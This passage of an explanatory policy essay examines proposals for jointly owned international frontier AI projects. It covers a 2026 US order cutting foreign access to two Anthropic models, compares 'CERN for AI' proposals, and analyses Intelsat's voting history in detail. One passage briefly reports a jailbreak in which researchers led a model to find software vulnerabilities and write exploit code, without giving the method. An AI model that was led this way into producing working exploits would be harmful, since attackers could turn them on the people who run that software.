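# Joint international frontier AI projects: who would own, govern and use the most capable systems

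## What is a joint frontier AI project, and what is it meant to prevent?

A joint frontier AI project is one in which several governments together fund, own or direct the building of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies build those systems today, and the three that come up most often in this debate, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are all within reach of American law (DeepMind is based in London, but Google owns it). Joint projects so far exist mainly as proposals in essays, speeches and policy papers. Advocates usually point to an older venture in which states pooled money and shared control: CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva; Intelsat, the consortium that ran the first global system of communications satellites; the aircraft maker Airbus; or ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in France.

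Two worries drive the proposals, and some people hold only one of them. The first is that a single state or company could have the best systems to itself and decide who else may use them, and on what terms. The second is that developers who expect a rival to overtake them have a reason to skimp on safety. A shared laboratory might end that rivalry. The first worry was fairly abstract until June 2026, when the US government cut foreigners off from two AI models in a single evening.

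### The access order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models, inside and outside the United States (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its older models stayed available.

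The government's reason was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had led Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the flaw or to pull the model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Anthropic replied that every other model it tried, including several weaker ones of its own, could produce the same exploit. An outsider cannot easily settle this, but the government relented within three weeks, after Anthropic had trained one new filter and made some promises, which is some evidence that the flaw was less serious than Sacks said.

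The Commerce Department decided on its own, so users abroad had no say, whatever the merits of the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of its export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. According to Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (2026), the order was the first export control aimed at specific AI models. Its legal basis was doubtful. Rozenshtein thinks the department was probably relying on the regulations that contain the "deemed export" rule, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. But he points out that export law has not traditionally covered foreigners who merely use American software over a network. Bloomberg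 Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also argues that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, stretched the law.

The US government and Anthropic also settled the models' return between themselves. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of major US firms and government agencies, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the US government, according to Stanciuc (2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

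*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes how politicians abroad reacted with alarm. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, classed AI with electricity as infrastructure that a foreign owner can shut off. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to form a consortium with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom to pool compute. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed overreliance on particular models and said it was never a good idea to have only one option.

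Some of this was overdone. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so no hospital can have come to depend on it very deeply, and Anthropic's previous models were available throughout. The practical harm was probably small, but foreign governments now had a specific, dated example of something they had previously only argued about. A milder example soon followed. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch its GPT-5.6 model only to partners the government had vetted, then released it publicly after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department.

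### Weights, compute and access over a network

The order took effect within hours because of the way companies sell AI, and a few technical terms are needed to see why.

A trained model consists of numbers, often many billions of them, called weights. During training, computers process enormous quantities of text and other data and adjust the weights a little at a time until the model does its tasks well. Compute means the chips and computing time this takes. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of individual arithmetic operations it takes. A developer needs compute both to train the model and to run it each time someone uses it.

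Training costs a great deal, but its product, the model's weights, is only a file. Anyone with a copy and enough computers to run it can use the model and alter it, for example by training it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Stolen or leaked weights therefore cannot be recovered in any useful sense, because the owner still has the originals and others now have copies.

Most users have API access to a model and never handle its weights. They send a request over the network, the model runs on machines that the developer controls, and only the answer comes back. Reddie describes the legal puzzle of the June order this way: the weights of American models stay in the United States, while the use of a capability goes abroad. The operator of such a service can set the price, keep records of what people ask, filter the answers, and stop the service. It can also give different customers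 different versions of one model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June every foreign customer had only API access, so a letter to one company was enough to cut them off.

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights and anyone may download them. After that, a government has no operator through which to cut off access and no practical way to recall the copies. Had Fable 5 been an open-weight model, the Commerce Department could still have pressured Anthropic, but users in London or Ottawa with a copy on their own machines would have kept using it.

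### Why publishing the models may not be enough

So a government that fears being cut off could encourage companies to publish their models, then use those models itself. This would cost much less than a joint project, but companies decide whether to publish, and they are keeping back their strongest models.

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They told her that both have unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, that the companies have struggled to make these safe enough for the public, and that staff are discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some want to stop training new ones altogether. The sources are anonymous, and people who leak to reporters tend to be the worried ones, but Anthropic's own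 statements also support the general picture. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company described an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data, and which it had no plans to release. Anthropic called it a routine research version and said the improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. By November the gap between unreleased and public models was visible to everyone, after an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a publicly readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

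If leading developers routinely withhold their most capable models, open-weight models will give other countries only what those developers choose to release, and API access to the withheld models will not be for sale. A government that wanted a say over such a model, or simply wanted to know what it could do, would need some standing inside the organisation that built it. This is perhaps the best reason to consider a joint project, and it is more recent than most of the proposals. It also creates a problem for them, because a joint laboratory would sooner or later have a model that its own staff thought too dangerous to distribute. Its members would then have to decide whether "shared" still meant that each of them could use it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that a model can do damage without being released, so keeping it internal does not make it safe.

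Two other objections apply even to models that are published. The first is that downloaded weights are of little use without compute, and the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to figures from the research firm Epoch AI that Nolan cites. A middle power, meaning a country with significant AI resources other than those two, could run a published frontier model for some of its researchers but might struggle to run it for its whole health service. The second objection is that anyone else can download the model too. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Axios in July that within 18 months today's cyber capabilities, and worse biological and nuclear ones, could be in open models that no government controls. He has a commercial interest in closed models, but nobody disputes that a published model can't be withdrawn.

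### Four things a project can share

The words "joint" and "shared" are imprecise. Two governments may both say they share a project when one has the machines and the other gets a discount. Members can divide at least four things among themselves, and the June order helps distinguish them because a different party held each one at the time.

| What members can share | Who had it for Fable 5 in June 2026 | What a joint project could give a member |
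|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Anthropic's investors, Amazon among them | A stake in the organisation, or legal title to the model |
| Decisions | Anthropic's management, until the Commerce Department overrode it | Votes, or a veto on training, release and access |
| Physical custody | Anthropic and the cloud companies that run Claude | Data centres on its soil, a copy of the weights, or part of a key that unlocks them |
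| Use and profit | Customers worldwide (use); Anthropic (revenue) | Guaranteed API access, computing time, a share of income |

A project can share ownership, governance or use and leave the other two with a single party. The simplest case is sharing only use. A country signs a contract that promises its hospitals and universities access to the best model, at a good price, for ten years. It has no stake, no vote and no copy of the weights. Until the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic's foreign customers were in much the same position, but without a ten-year guarantee.

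Owning a stake in an AI company protects access to its models less than one might expect. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies it with compute, and sells Claude through its own cloud service. Yet when Amazon's researchers reported the jailbreak, the government's response took the models off Amazon's cloud along with everyone else's. An investor has a claim on profits and perhaps some shareholder votes, but neither helps much against a regulator.

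Custody of a model can matter more than votes over its use, although most of the detailed proposals spend most of their pages on voting. Suppose a project has ten member states, with its data centres in one of them, and the members vote nine to one to give all ten access to a new model, with the host voting against. If the host's government then orders the operator to refuse foreign users, the vote remains valid but those users have no access. Custody determines who can act first, while the other members are still seeking legal advice. Members can spread custody by placing the weights in several countries or by secret sharing, a method of splitting a key so that only a set number of holders together can rebuild it. They would still have to agree on when to rebuild it.

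The order cut off access for Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers, and Rozenshtein notes that a control on the weights could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. A joint laboratory in the United States would employ people from every member state. On the theory behind the June letter, most of them would need a licence to do their jobs.

All this rests on one episode involving a private company, and a treaty organisation would start from a better position. CERN's convention makes it an intergovernmental body with legal privileges and immunities, and the London policy institute Chatham House argues that this insulates it from political pressure more than even a national laboratory can be. It is unclear how well such protection would hold for something the host regarded as a weapon, since particle physics has seldom been seen as one.

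### What people have meant by a "CERN for AI"

Most discussion of joint AI projects uses the label "CERN for AI", which people have applied to at least four different institutions. In late 2023, Darryl Wright complained in a project for an AI governance course that the proposals were vague and that he could not tell whether they aimed for safer AI or more capable AI. Because the label is ambiguous, two politicians can both endorse a "CERN for AI" when one pictures a laboratory that tests other people's models and the other pictures a state-backed competitor to OpenAI.

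Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, proposed an international AI project modelled on CERN in a New York Times opinion piece in the summer of 2017, which the blog New Savanna (2017) excerpted at the time. He thought university laboratories were too small to gather the talent that progress required, and industrial ones cared too much about short-term results. He envied CERN's thousands of scientists, billions in funding and habit of sharing results with the world. His project would have taught machines to read, and the result would have been a public good. A basic research institute of this kind is the version of a "CERN for AI" closest to the real CERN. His argument about scale has aged badly. He cited OpenAI, which had about 50 staff, as an example of how tiny even the largest open efforts were. Companies have since raised sums that no research council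 would consider, and few people now think governments must pool their money because industry cannot reach the necessary scale.

The phrase took on a much more radical meaning in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, when the British technology investor Ian Hogarth published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* in the Financial Times. He wanted legislators to question the heads of the leading companies under oath, and he wanted the companies to coordinate or even merge. His larger proposal was to end the private race by turning them into a CERN-like organisation. A column that Today in the Markets reposted describes this as an international agency to research AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people. In this version, CERN stands for a single laboratory that replaces its competitors.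 Hogarth's merger would produce a true monopoly only if governments also stopped new firms from starting up outside it, which makes this version much harder to bring about than the others. Whether such a laboratory would spread power or concentrate it is the most contested question in the debate.

In October 2023, Hassabis asked for something more modest. In remarks to the Guardian, which OODA Loop reprinted, he said the world should begin with a body like the IPCC, the UN panel that assesses climate science. Later he hoped to see "a Cern for AI safety" doing international research, and perhaps one day an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to audit AI systems. Marcus had by then moved in the same direction. Chatham House lists him among those who think the CERN model could take safety research beyond what any one firm or nation could manage. It also lists Hogarth,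 by then the chair of the UK's AI Safety Institute, for his interest in research in a controlled setting free of the profit motive.

A safety laboratory of this sort would study frontier models without making them, and would build tests, benchmarks and auditing tools. Chatham House warns that it would probably not control the most capable systems, so it would depend on companies for privileged access to their models and training data, and would tend to hear of new developments late. The laboratory could also lose access to the models it was set up to examine just when a government thought one of them dangerous. The British government's AI security institute had worked with Anthropic to probe Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but the June 2026 order still covered the institute's British staff because they are foreign nationals under American law.

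The last kind of joint project is regional, in which a group of countries outside the lead would pool money and compute to build their own frontier developer. The computer scientist Holger Hoos has described a CERN for AI as a "beacon" that would attract talent from all over the world, and Chatham House sees such a project as an alternative centre of expertise outside private industry. Lagodinsky's consortium of the EU and friendly middle powers has a similar aim but puts more emphasis on hardware, and the European Commission had already proposed laws to expand Europe's chip and data centre capacity a few days before the June order. A regional developer would join the race that Hogarth wanted to end. That may make things worse for anyone worried mainly about speed, but it is no objection for anyone worried mainly about control, because members who lost access to an American model could fall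 back on their own, even if it was worse.

In October 2026, CERN itself signed a statement of intent with the French company Mistral to develop an AI model of particle collisions. CERN describes the model as a tool for physics, and the project is not one of these four institutions.

Only the regional competitor and the single laboratory would build frontier AI, so only they are joint frontier AI projects in the strict sense. Hassabis, the best-placed of the idea's early supporters, described a safety laboratory in 2023, but by February 2025 he wanted a project that would build frontier AI. He said publicly that he would advocate a kind of CERN for AGI, an international research collaboration that would work at the frontier of building AGI and try to make it as safe as possible. In January 2026 he still spoke of an international CERN equivalent for AI, though New Savanna (2026) quotes him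 that month calling international cooperation "a little bit tricky at the moment". In April, according to Fortune (2026), he said that countries needed to coordinate more but that present geopolitics made this very hard. In July, a month after the access order, which he called "a bit of a wake-up call", he published his own plan.

That plan, which Hassabis sets out in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, is for an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices US stockbrokers under federal oversight. Companies would at first volunteer their frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger seemed to call for one. Hassabis does not mention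 CERN or a joint laboratory, but he may not have given up on the idea. He hopes the American body will lead to shared international standards, and in 2023 he had also imagined starting small and building up, though his first step then was an international scientific panel rather than a regulator in one country.

Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic also wanted a regulator that summer, a federal agency that could block a model's release, like the one that certifies aircraft. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted a US-led international forum modelled on the IAEA. All three schemes, including Hassabis's, would check models that private companies continued to build. Any of them might have spared Anthropic a letter that gave no standard, but they offer less to foreign governments. Hassabis writes that his framework would ideally lead to everyone having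 access to what AI brings, but he does not describe a mechanism for it.

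## How did Intelsat share control of a technology that one country led?

At the start of 1964, the United States was the only country that had developed and launched communications satellites. That August, it agreed to own a global satellite system jointly with its allies, through an organisation that became known as Intelsat. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research group Forethought, offers this arrangement as a template for an international project to build AGI, meaning AI that matches the most capable people. Of the ventures that advocates of joint AI projects usually cite, only Intelsat began with one member holding nearly all the technology.

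### Why the United States wanted partners

President Kennedy backed a global satellite system more to compete with the Soviet Union than to improve telephone service. The Soviets launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first man in space on 12 April 1961. Two days later Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. A report from Vice President Johnson recommended a Moon landing and a global system of communications satellites, and Kennedy announced both to Congress in May. The Americans were behind in the space race overall but ahead in communications satellites, so the second goal promised a quicker victory. Officials also wanted American satellites to reach newly independent countries, where they hoped to spread American culture and loosen ties with the former colonial powers.

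Their other worry was AT&T, an American company that owned most of the country's domestic telephone service and nearly all its international service. In the summer of 1960 it told the Federal Communications Commission, the industry's regulator, that it planned a global satellite system of its own. It was working on satellites in medium orbits, which move across the sky as seen from the ground, so an operator needs many of them and each ground station needs expensive equipment to follow them. A satellite about 35,800 kilometres above the equator orbits at the same rate as the Earth turns, so it stays over one spot, and three can cover most of the world. AT&T also had little commercial reason to serve poor countries, since most traffic ran between the United States and Europe. Its network would probably have been the fastest way to get some kind of international service, but the government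 expected it to be a private monopoly for rich countries.

U.S. officials and senators then disagreed about who should own the alternative. The Defense Department preferred a private owner because it thought legislation would take too long, while the State and Justice Departments wanted a public one. In the Senate, Estes Kefauver filibustered for public ownership, and Robert Kerr wanted the telecommunications companies to take the lead (Pelton, 2025, *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry*). Pelton worked at the company that the compromise created.

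The Communications Satellite Act of August 1962 created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT, a private company with a public mandate to set up a global satellite system with other countries. Telephone and telegraph carriers held half its shares and the public held the other half. Each group had six of the fifteen board seats, and the President appointed the other three directors. COMSAT raised $200 million by selling shares in June 1964.

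Forethought emphasizes that the United States committed itself to working with partners before consulting any of them, and without a serious plan for how a joint system would work. That is good evidence that a leader can have reasons of its own to share. But the Americans could never have run the system entirely alone. They could have launched a satellite without French consent, but they couldn't have connected a call to Paris, because a satellite link needs an earth station at each end. Countries also allocate radio frequencies through an international body in which each has one vote.

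### What the allies got in 1964

American officials first hoped to make separate deals with individual countries. The Europeans refused. When COMSAT tried again in March 1964 to replace a joint negotiation with bilateral talks, the chairman of the European conference replied that its members were "determined to negotiate in common". The United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to the European bloc.

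The United States kept decolonising countries and the Soviet Union out of the early talks on Intelsat. American officials expected the decolonising countries to favour one vote per country, and feared that the Soviet Union would use the United Nations to stall. Grosselin argues in the Space Force Journal that Washington put cooperation with decolonising countries ahead of short-term economic gain. That may have been its aim, but it did not let those countries help write the rules. When Soviet officials met the Americans in Geneva in June 1964, they objected that the US majority was based on telephone traffic and took little account of television. The Americans replied that a country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years.

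The US State Department's private *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964), written for a meeting with the Europeans in Rome that February, observed that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak" in the system's early years, while the country had a monopoly of the rockets and the technology. The department expected the Europeans to press for assurances about the permanent organisation, and thought the United States might have to give them in return for COMSAT managing the first one. The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system and had concluded that they could not. So the two sides agreed on interim arrangements that favoured the United States, with a commitment to renegotiate them within a few years.

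Fifteen countries signed on 20 August 1964, according to Via Satellite's *SSPI Timeline* (2010). One agreement was for governments, and a linked one was for the bodies that would invest and operate, such as COMSAT or the British Postmaster General. Each body had a percentage quota that set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The estimated cost in the agreement was $200 million, so each percentage point cost $2 million. COMSAT owed $122 million for the American share, and the Vatican owed $100,000 for a twentieth of a point. Users paid for the circuits they used, and part of that money went back to the investors in proportion to their quotas. Countries that did not join could still lease channels, according to Slotten's *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System* (2015).

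The negotiators based the quotas on expected use, which they estimated from international telephone traffic and domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. Including the domestic calls raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Slotten found that Britain explicitly took the International Monetary Fund, where votes are weighted, as its model, and that Western Europe also did better from weighting than most of the world, so weighted voting was not something the Americans imposed on reluctant Europeans.

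### Working out the votes

Forethought says the United States started with a 60.1% share that could never fall below 50.5%, but these figures are inconsistent. Newcomers could together take at most 17% of the votes, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore fall to 60.1 × 0.83 = 49.9%.

The annex to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the American quota as 61.0. Multiplied by 0.83, that is 50.6%, close to Forethought's floor. The opening figure is 0.9 points too low and needs correcting, because it would put the American share at 49.9%. The other members could then have combined to outvote the United States on ordinary business, which they could never do at 50.6%.

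| Group | Votes at the start | Votes if newcomers took all 17 points |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Fifteen European states | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

Members made decisions through an Interim Communications Satellite Committee. It was meant to seek unanimity, but if that failed, a simple majority of the votes cast could decide ordinary matters, and the United States held a majority by itself. The only practical constraint on the United States was the quorum, which required other members with 8.5 points of the vote to be present.

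Decisions on fourteen listed matters needed at least 12.5 points more than the largest member's vote. These matters included the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches, charges to users, newcomers' quotas and COMSAT's pay. At the start, the United States held 61 points, so the threshold was 73.5. All the other members together had 39, which guaranteed the United States a veto over everything on the list.

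The United States needed another 12.5 points from those 39, so opponents could block a listed decision only if they held more than 26.5. The Europeans had 30.5 and could block a decision if they voted together, since Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points to add to the American vote. But the block failed if European members with 4 or more points sided with the Americans. France or West Germany, with 6.1 points each, could break it alone, and Italy and Switzerland could break it together with 4.2. Britain (8.4), France and West Germany had only 20.6 points between them, so they could not block a decision without other members. The Europeans' insistence on negotiating as a bloc was sensible preparation for voting under these rules.

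A rule for deadlocks further weakened the Europeans' power to block decisions. If the committee had not decided on the type of satellite, budget categories, particular contracts or launches within sixty days of a proposal, the required margin fell from 12.5 points to 8.5. Canada had 3.75 points, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2.0, which adds up to exactly 8.5. The Europeans could therefore delay a contract for sixty days, after which the United States could pass it without them if Canada, Australia and Japan all agreed. Britain's 8.4 points alone would have left the United States a tenth of a point short.

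The fallback did not fully stop the Europeans from blocking decisions permanently, although Forethought describes it as doing so. It did not cover user charges, newcomers' quotas or COMSAT's pay, on which a united Europe could hold out indefinitely. On the four matters it did cover, it applied only to the first experimental satellites and the basic global system, which the founders hoped to complete in late 1967. Any later improvement needed the full 12.5 points.

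The three allies had exactly 8.5 points, so even one small newcomer pushed their total below the threshold. But newcomers also brought votes that the United States could seek. Once newcomers held about 4.4% of the total, they and the three allies together had 12.5 points, enough to pass any listed decision without European support. The Europeans could slow this down because they had a say over each newcomer's quota, but their position was probably less safe than the founding table suggested.

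Most decisions were unanimous, but the voting rules may still have influenced them, since a member that knows it will be outvoted may prefer to trade its consent for a contract or a change of wording.

### COMSAT as both voter and manager

Under the 1964 agreement COMSAT also managed the system. It designed, bought and operated the satellites according to the committee's general policies and specific instructions. As the American investor, it cast the 61 American votes on that committee, which gave it a majority on ordinary matters, so on those matters it could decide its own instructions. Pelton recalls that John Johnson, a COMSAT vice president, chaired the committee for part of this period.

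The fourteen listed matters were the main check on COMSAT's control. COMSAT could not place a contract worth more than $500,000, set its own fee or pass a budget without support from other members. It also had to seek the best equipment at the best price. Where bids were comparable, it had to spread contracts among member countries roughly by quota, but few countries could match American suppliers then. The new procurement rules did not apply to the first satellite, Early Bird, because COMSAT had ordered it from Hughes Aircraft before the agreement, and the members had to accept existing contracts as commitments. Early Bird was launched in April 1965 and could carry 240 voice circuits or one black-and-white television channel.

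Members had custody of one part of the system, the earth stations. NASA notes that Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Brazil and Japan already had stations when Early Bird launched. COMSAT had custody of the satellites and the equipment that controlled them, and the rockets were American.

Intelsat's members and their companies could use inventions that came directly from its contracts without paying royalties, but only to make equipment for Intelsat's own system. The agreement excluded anything about launchers. These terms were narrower than the free access to all inventions and technical information that Forethought lists among the members' benefits.

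The American government used that exclusion to protect the single system. Rostow (1967), in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)*, told federal departments that the United States could refuse satellite technology and launches to countries that would use them in ways inconsistent with one global commercial system. Officials were to enforce this through arms-export licences and export licences from the Commerce Department, which cut foreigners off from Fable 5 in 2026. But the directive exempted any information that the 1964 agreement obliged the United States to disclose. This is modest evidence that a treaty can constrain export officials, at least where its wording is specific.

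France and West Germany ran into this policy when they asked the United States to launch Symphonie, their own communications satellite. NASA's Thomas Paine turned them down in 1968. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, they had no rocket that could launch it at the time. By 1971 European launchers were in development and American officials had changed their minds. A NASA paper said the Europeans needed to feel that they were "partners and not puppets". An American rocket launched Symphonie in 1974. Pelton traces Ariane, the European rocket that arrived in 1979, to the wish to sell launches to Intelsat. The 1968 refusal must have strengthened the case for building it.

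### The renegotiation

The interim agreement required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the members aimed to have them in force a year later. They did not come into force until February 1973. Under the 1964 text, the interim terms stayed in effect until new ones replaced them, so the delay prolonged American control. Forethought found that the US side had hoped from the beginning to make the interim period last as long as possible.

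A COMSAT History interview with Abbott Washburn, one of the American negotiators, describes Intelsat in its first six years as "very much a creature of the United States". The conference that changed this opened in Washington in 1969, and meetings continued for two more years. Japan and Australia proposed the compromise that developed into the final text. The United States had brought in both countries, along with a third ally, as a counterweight to Europe, but it could not count on them to defend its privileges under the interim arrangements for ever. The membership had also changed by 1971, when 85 nations formed the permanent organisation, according to Katkin's *Communication Breakdown*.

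The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) gave each state one vote in an Assembly of Parties, where substantive decisions needed the support of two thirds of those voting. The Assembly could amend the treaty and confirm the director general, but on general policy it mostly made recommendations. A second body, for the investing operators, also gave each member one vote, though Forethought's summary table mistakenly lists its votes as weighted.

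A Board of Governors with about twenty members held most of the power, including control of budgets, contracts and charges. Governors had votes in proportion to actual use of the system, up to a limit of 40% each. Any excess was divided equally among the other governors, which gave the smallest the largest proportional gain. If American use had earned 52% of the votes, for example, nineteen other governors would have shared the 12 surplus points and received about 0.6 each. That would have increased the vote of a governor with 1.5 points by about 42%, and that of a governor with 10 points by about 6%.

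To pass a substantive decision, the board needed the support of either at least four governors holding two thirds of the votes or all but three governors, whatever their votes. The United States, whose share was capped at 40%, could block the first route alone because the others' 60% fell short of two thirds. But on a board of twenty, any seventeen governors could use the second route, so the United States needed three other governors on its side to block both. It had therefore lost its outright veto as well as its majority.

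COMSAT lost its management role more gradually. It kept a contract for technical and operational services for six years, until 1979, while a director general and an international staff took over. Intelsat's headquarters stayed in Washington.

How much the United States gave up depends on when the important decisions came. By 1973 Intelsat had chosen geostationary satellites over AT&T's medium-orbit design, achieved global coverage (in 1969, in time for the Moon landing broadcast) and bought most of its hardware from American firms. Forethought argues that these early choices were what Washington cared about, and that it was willing to trade later influence for them. The 1964 position paper supports this reading. The Europeans also got what they had bargained for, after almost nine years.

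### Competition and privatisation

Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Its Soviet rival, Intersputnik, created in 1971, stayed small. More serious competition came from Intelsat's own members. Canada launched a domestic communications satellite in 1972, the United States followed in 1974, and regional systems such as Europe's Eutelsat began operating in the 1980s. The 1971 agreement required members planning a separate international system to consult the Assembly about technical compatibility and economic harm to Intelsat, but the Assembly could only make recommendations.

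Then the United States abandoned the idea of a single system. In 1983 American companies applied to compete with Intelsat, and President Reagan allowed it the following year. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988, and in the 1990s cables took over most ordinary telephone traffic between fixed points.

Intelsat found it hard to respond to competition because it had to charge every customer the same rate for the same kind of service. When rivals forced its prices down on busy routes between rich countries, it also had to cut them for poor countries, where it could otherwise have charged far more. Rich members lost interest in supporting it, and after the Cold War the United States had less reason to court developing countries with satellites. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

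Intelsat had already done what its founders set out to do, and later technology made a single global system unnecessary, so its history need not be read as the failure of a joint institution. But it does suggest that a joint project lasts only while its strongest member sees a purpose in it. A shared AI laboratory whose main job was to prevent a race would be in trouble if the United States decided, as it did with satellites in 1984, that competition was better.

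### How far the comparison with AI holds

Intelsat's members shared a commercial system after largely removing its military part. In early 1964 the Pentagon hoped to share COMSAT's satellites and was considering using about half their capacity. Sweden and Austria reportedly said flatly that they could not take part in such a system, and a British official relayed the European view that the plan was a "political non-starter". General James O'Connell, the President's telecommunications adviser, warned the President that the plan would make American talk of a peaceful global system look hypocritical. By 1967 the United States had a separate defence network. The 1971 Intelsat agreement exempted satellites built solely for national security.

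Frontier AI is much harder to divide in this way. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were one model, and the ability that helps a company find flaws in its software also helps an attacker. A government could train a separate military model, but the shared one would still have the dangerous abilities. Forethought accepts that military uses make a joint project more difficult. It suggests giving only a few founders full access to the technology, or limiting membership, perhaps to the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Limiting membership to the Five Eyes would exclude France and Germany, where politicians reacted with alarm to the June order.

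Even with the military part removed, American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat, as an international organisation, to get technical information from military satellite programmes. The same problem would affect a joint AI laboratory's core work much more directly. Intelsat could buy finished satellites from Hughes without knowing everything Hughes knew about defence projects, but a laboratory would struggle to do any research if its foreign researchers could not see the weights or the training methods.

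The stakes are also higher for AI. Forethought compares a satellite communications market of around $23 billion a year with an AI market of more than $600 billion, and argues that allies will accept a small share of something so valuable. That is plausible, but the value of AI also gives the leader a stronger reason to keep it to itself. Members could also use their access to AI to build weapons, a risk that sharing telephone circuits did not pose in 1964.

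The US government also had more freedom to shape industry in the 1960s. It had paid for much of the early research and controlled every American launcher, so it could create COMSAT by statute before a satellite industry had any customers. AT&T was powerful, but its satellite network was still a plan. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already have models, customers and data centres, so Congress would have to buy them out, compel them or persuade them to work for a joint body.

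Allies are in a stronger position on AI than they were on satellites in one respect. The United States needed them for earth stations and votes on frequencies, but not for the satellites themselves. It depends on TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, for AI chips, and on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines TSMC uses. Forethought thinks this should win allies better terms, though perhaps after slower negotiations. But the leverage belongs mainly to Taiwan and the Netherlands, and Canada or Britain could use it only if those two were willing to bargain as part of a bloc. It might also fade once American factories can make the chips or the United States has bought enough of them.

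Intelsat gave the United States early control in exchange for later renegotiation, which is perhaps the least safe part of the precedent to copy. The exchange worked because everyone in 1964 expected the American lead to shrink. The Europeans could accept poor terms because they expected to bargain from a better position later, and the Americans wanted a deal while their own position was strongest. An AI leader might instead expect its lead to grow, particularly if its models speed up the research that produces the next ones. It would then have little reason to offer a renegotiation, and its partners would have little reason to trust such an offer. If the founders also copied the clause that kept the 1964 terms in force until new ones replaced them, the leader could let the talks drag on while it grew stronger.

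## What do CERN, Airbus and ITER show about sharing cost, work and knowledge?

Intelsat bought most of its satellites ready-made from American firms, so its members argued mainly about votes, contracts and charges. The members of CERN, Airbus and ITER also had to agree on who would do the work and who could use the results.

### CERN

CERN runs particle accelerators, which physicists use to study what matter is made of. Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), each member state has one vote in the governing Council, however much it pays. Every three years the Council sets a new scale of contributions based on each country's average national income over the latest three years for which statistics are available. It can cap the largest share or reduce a poorer member's bill.

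CERN's Council adopts budgets by a two-thirds majority of the members voting. CERN has 25 members, so if all of them vote, a budget needs 17 votes and nine countries can block it. Germany pays about a fifth of the total, and Germany, Britain, France and Italy together pay more than half, but those four have only four votes and would need five more countries to block a budget. Under Intelsat's 1964 rules, which weighted votes by investment share, the four voting together would have won every ordinary vote.

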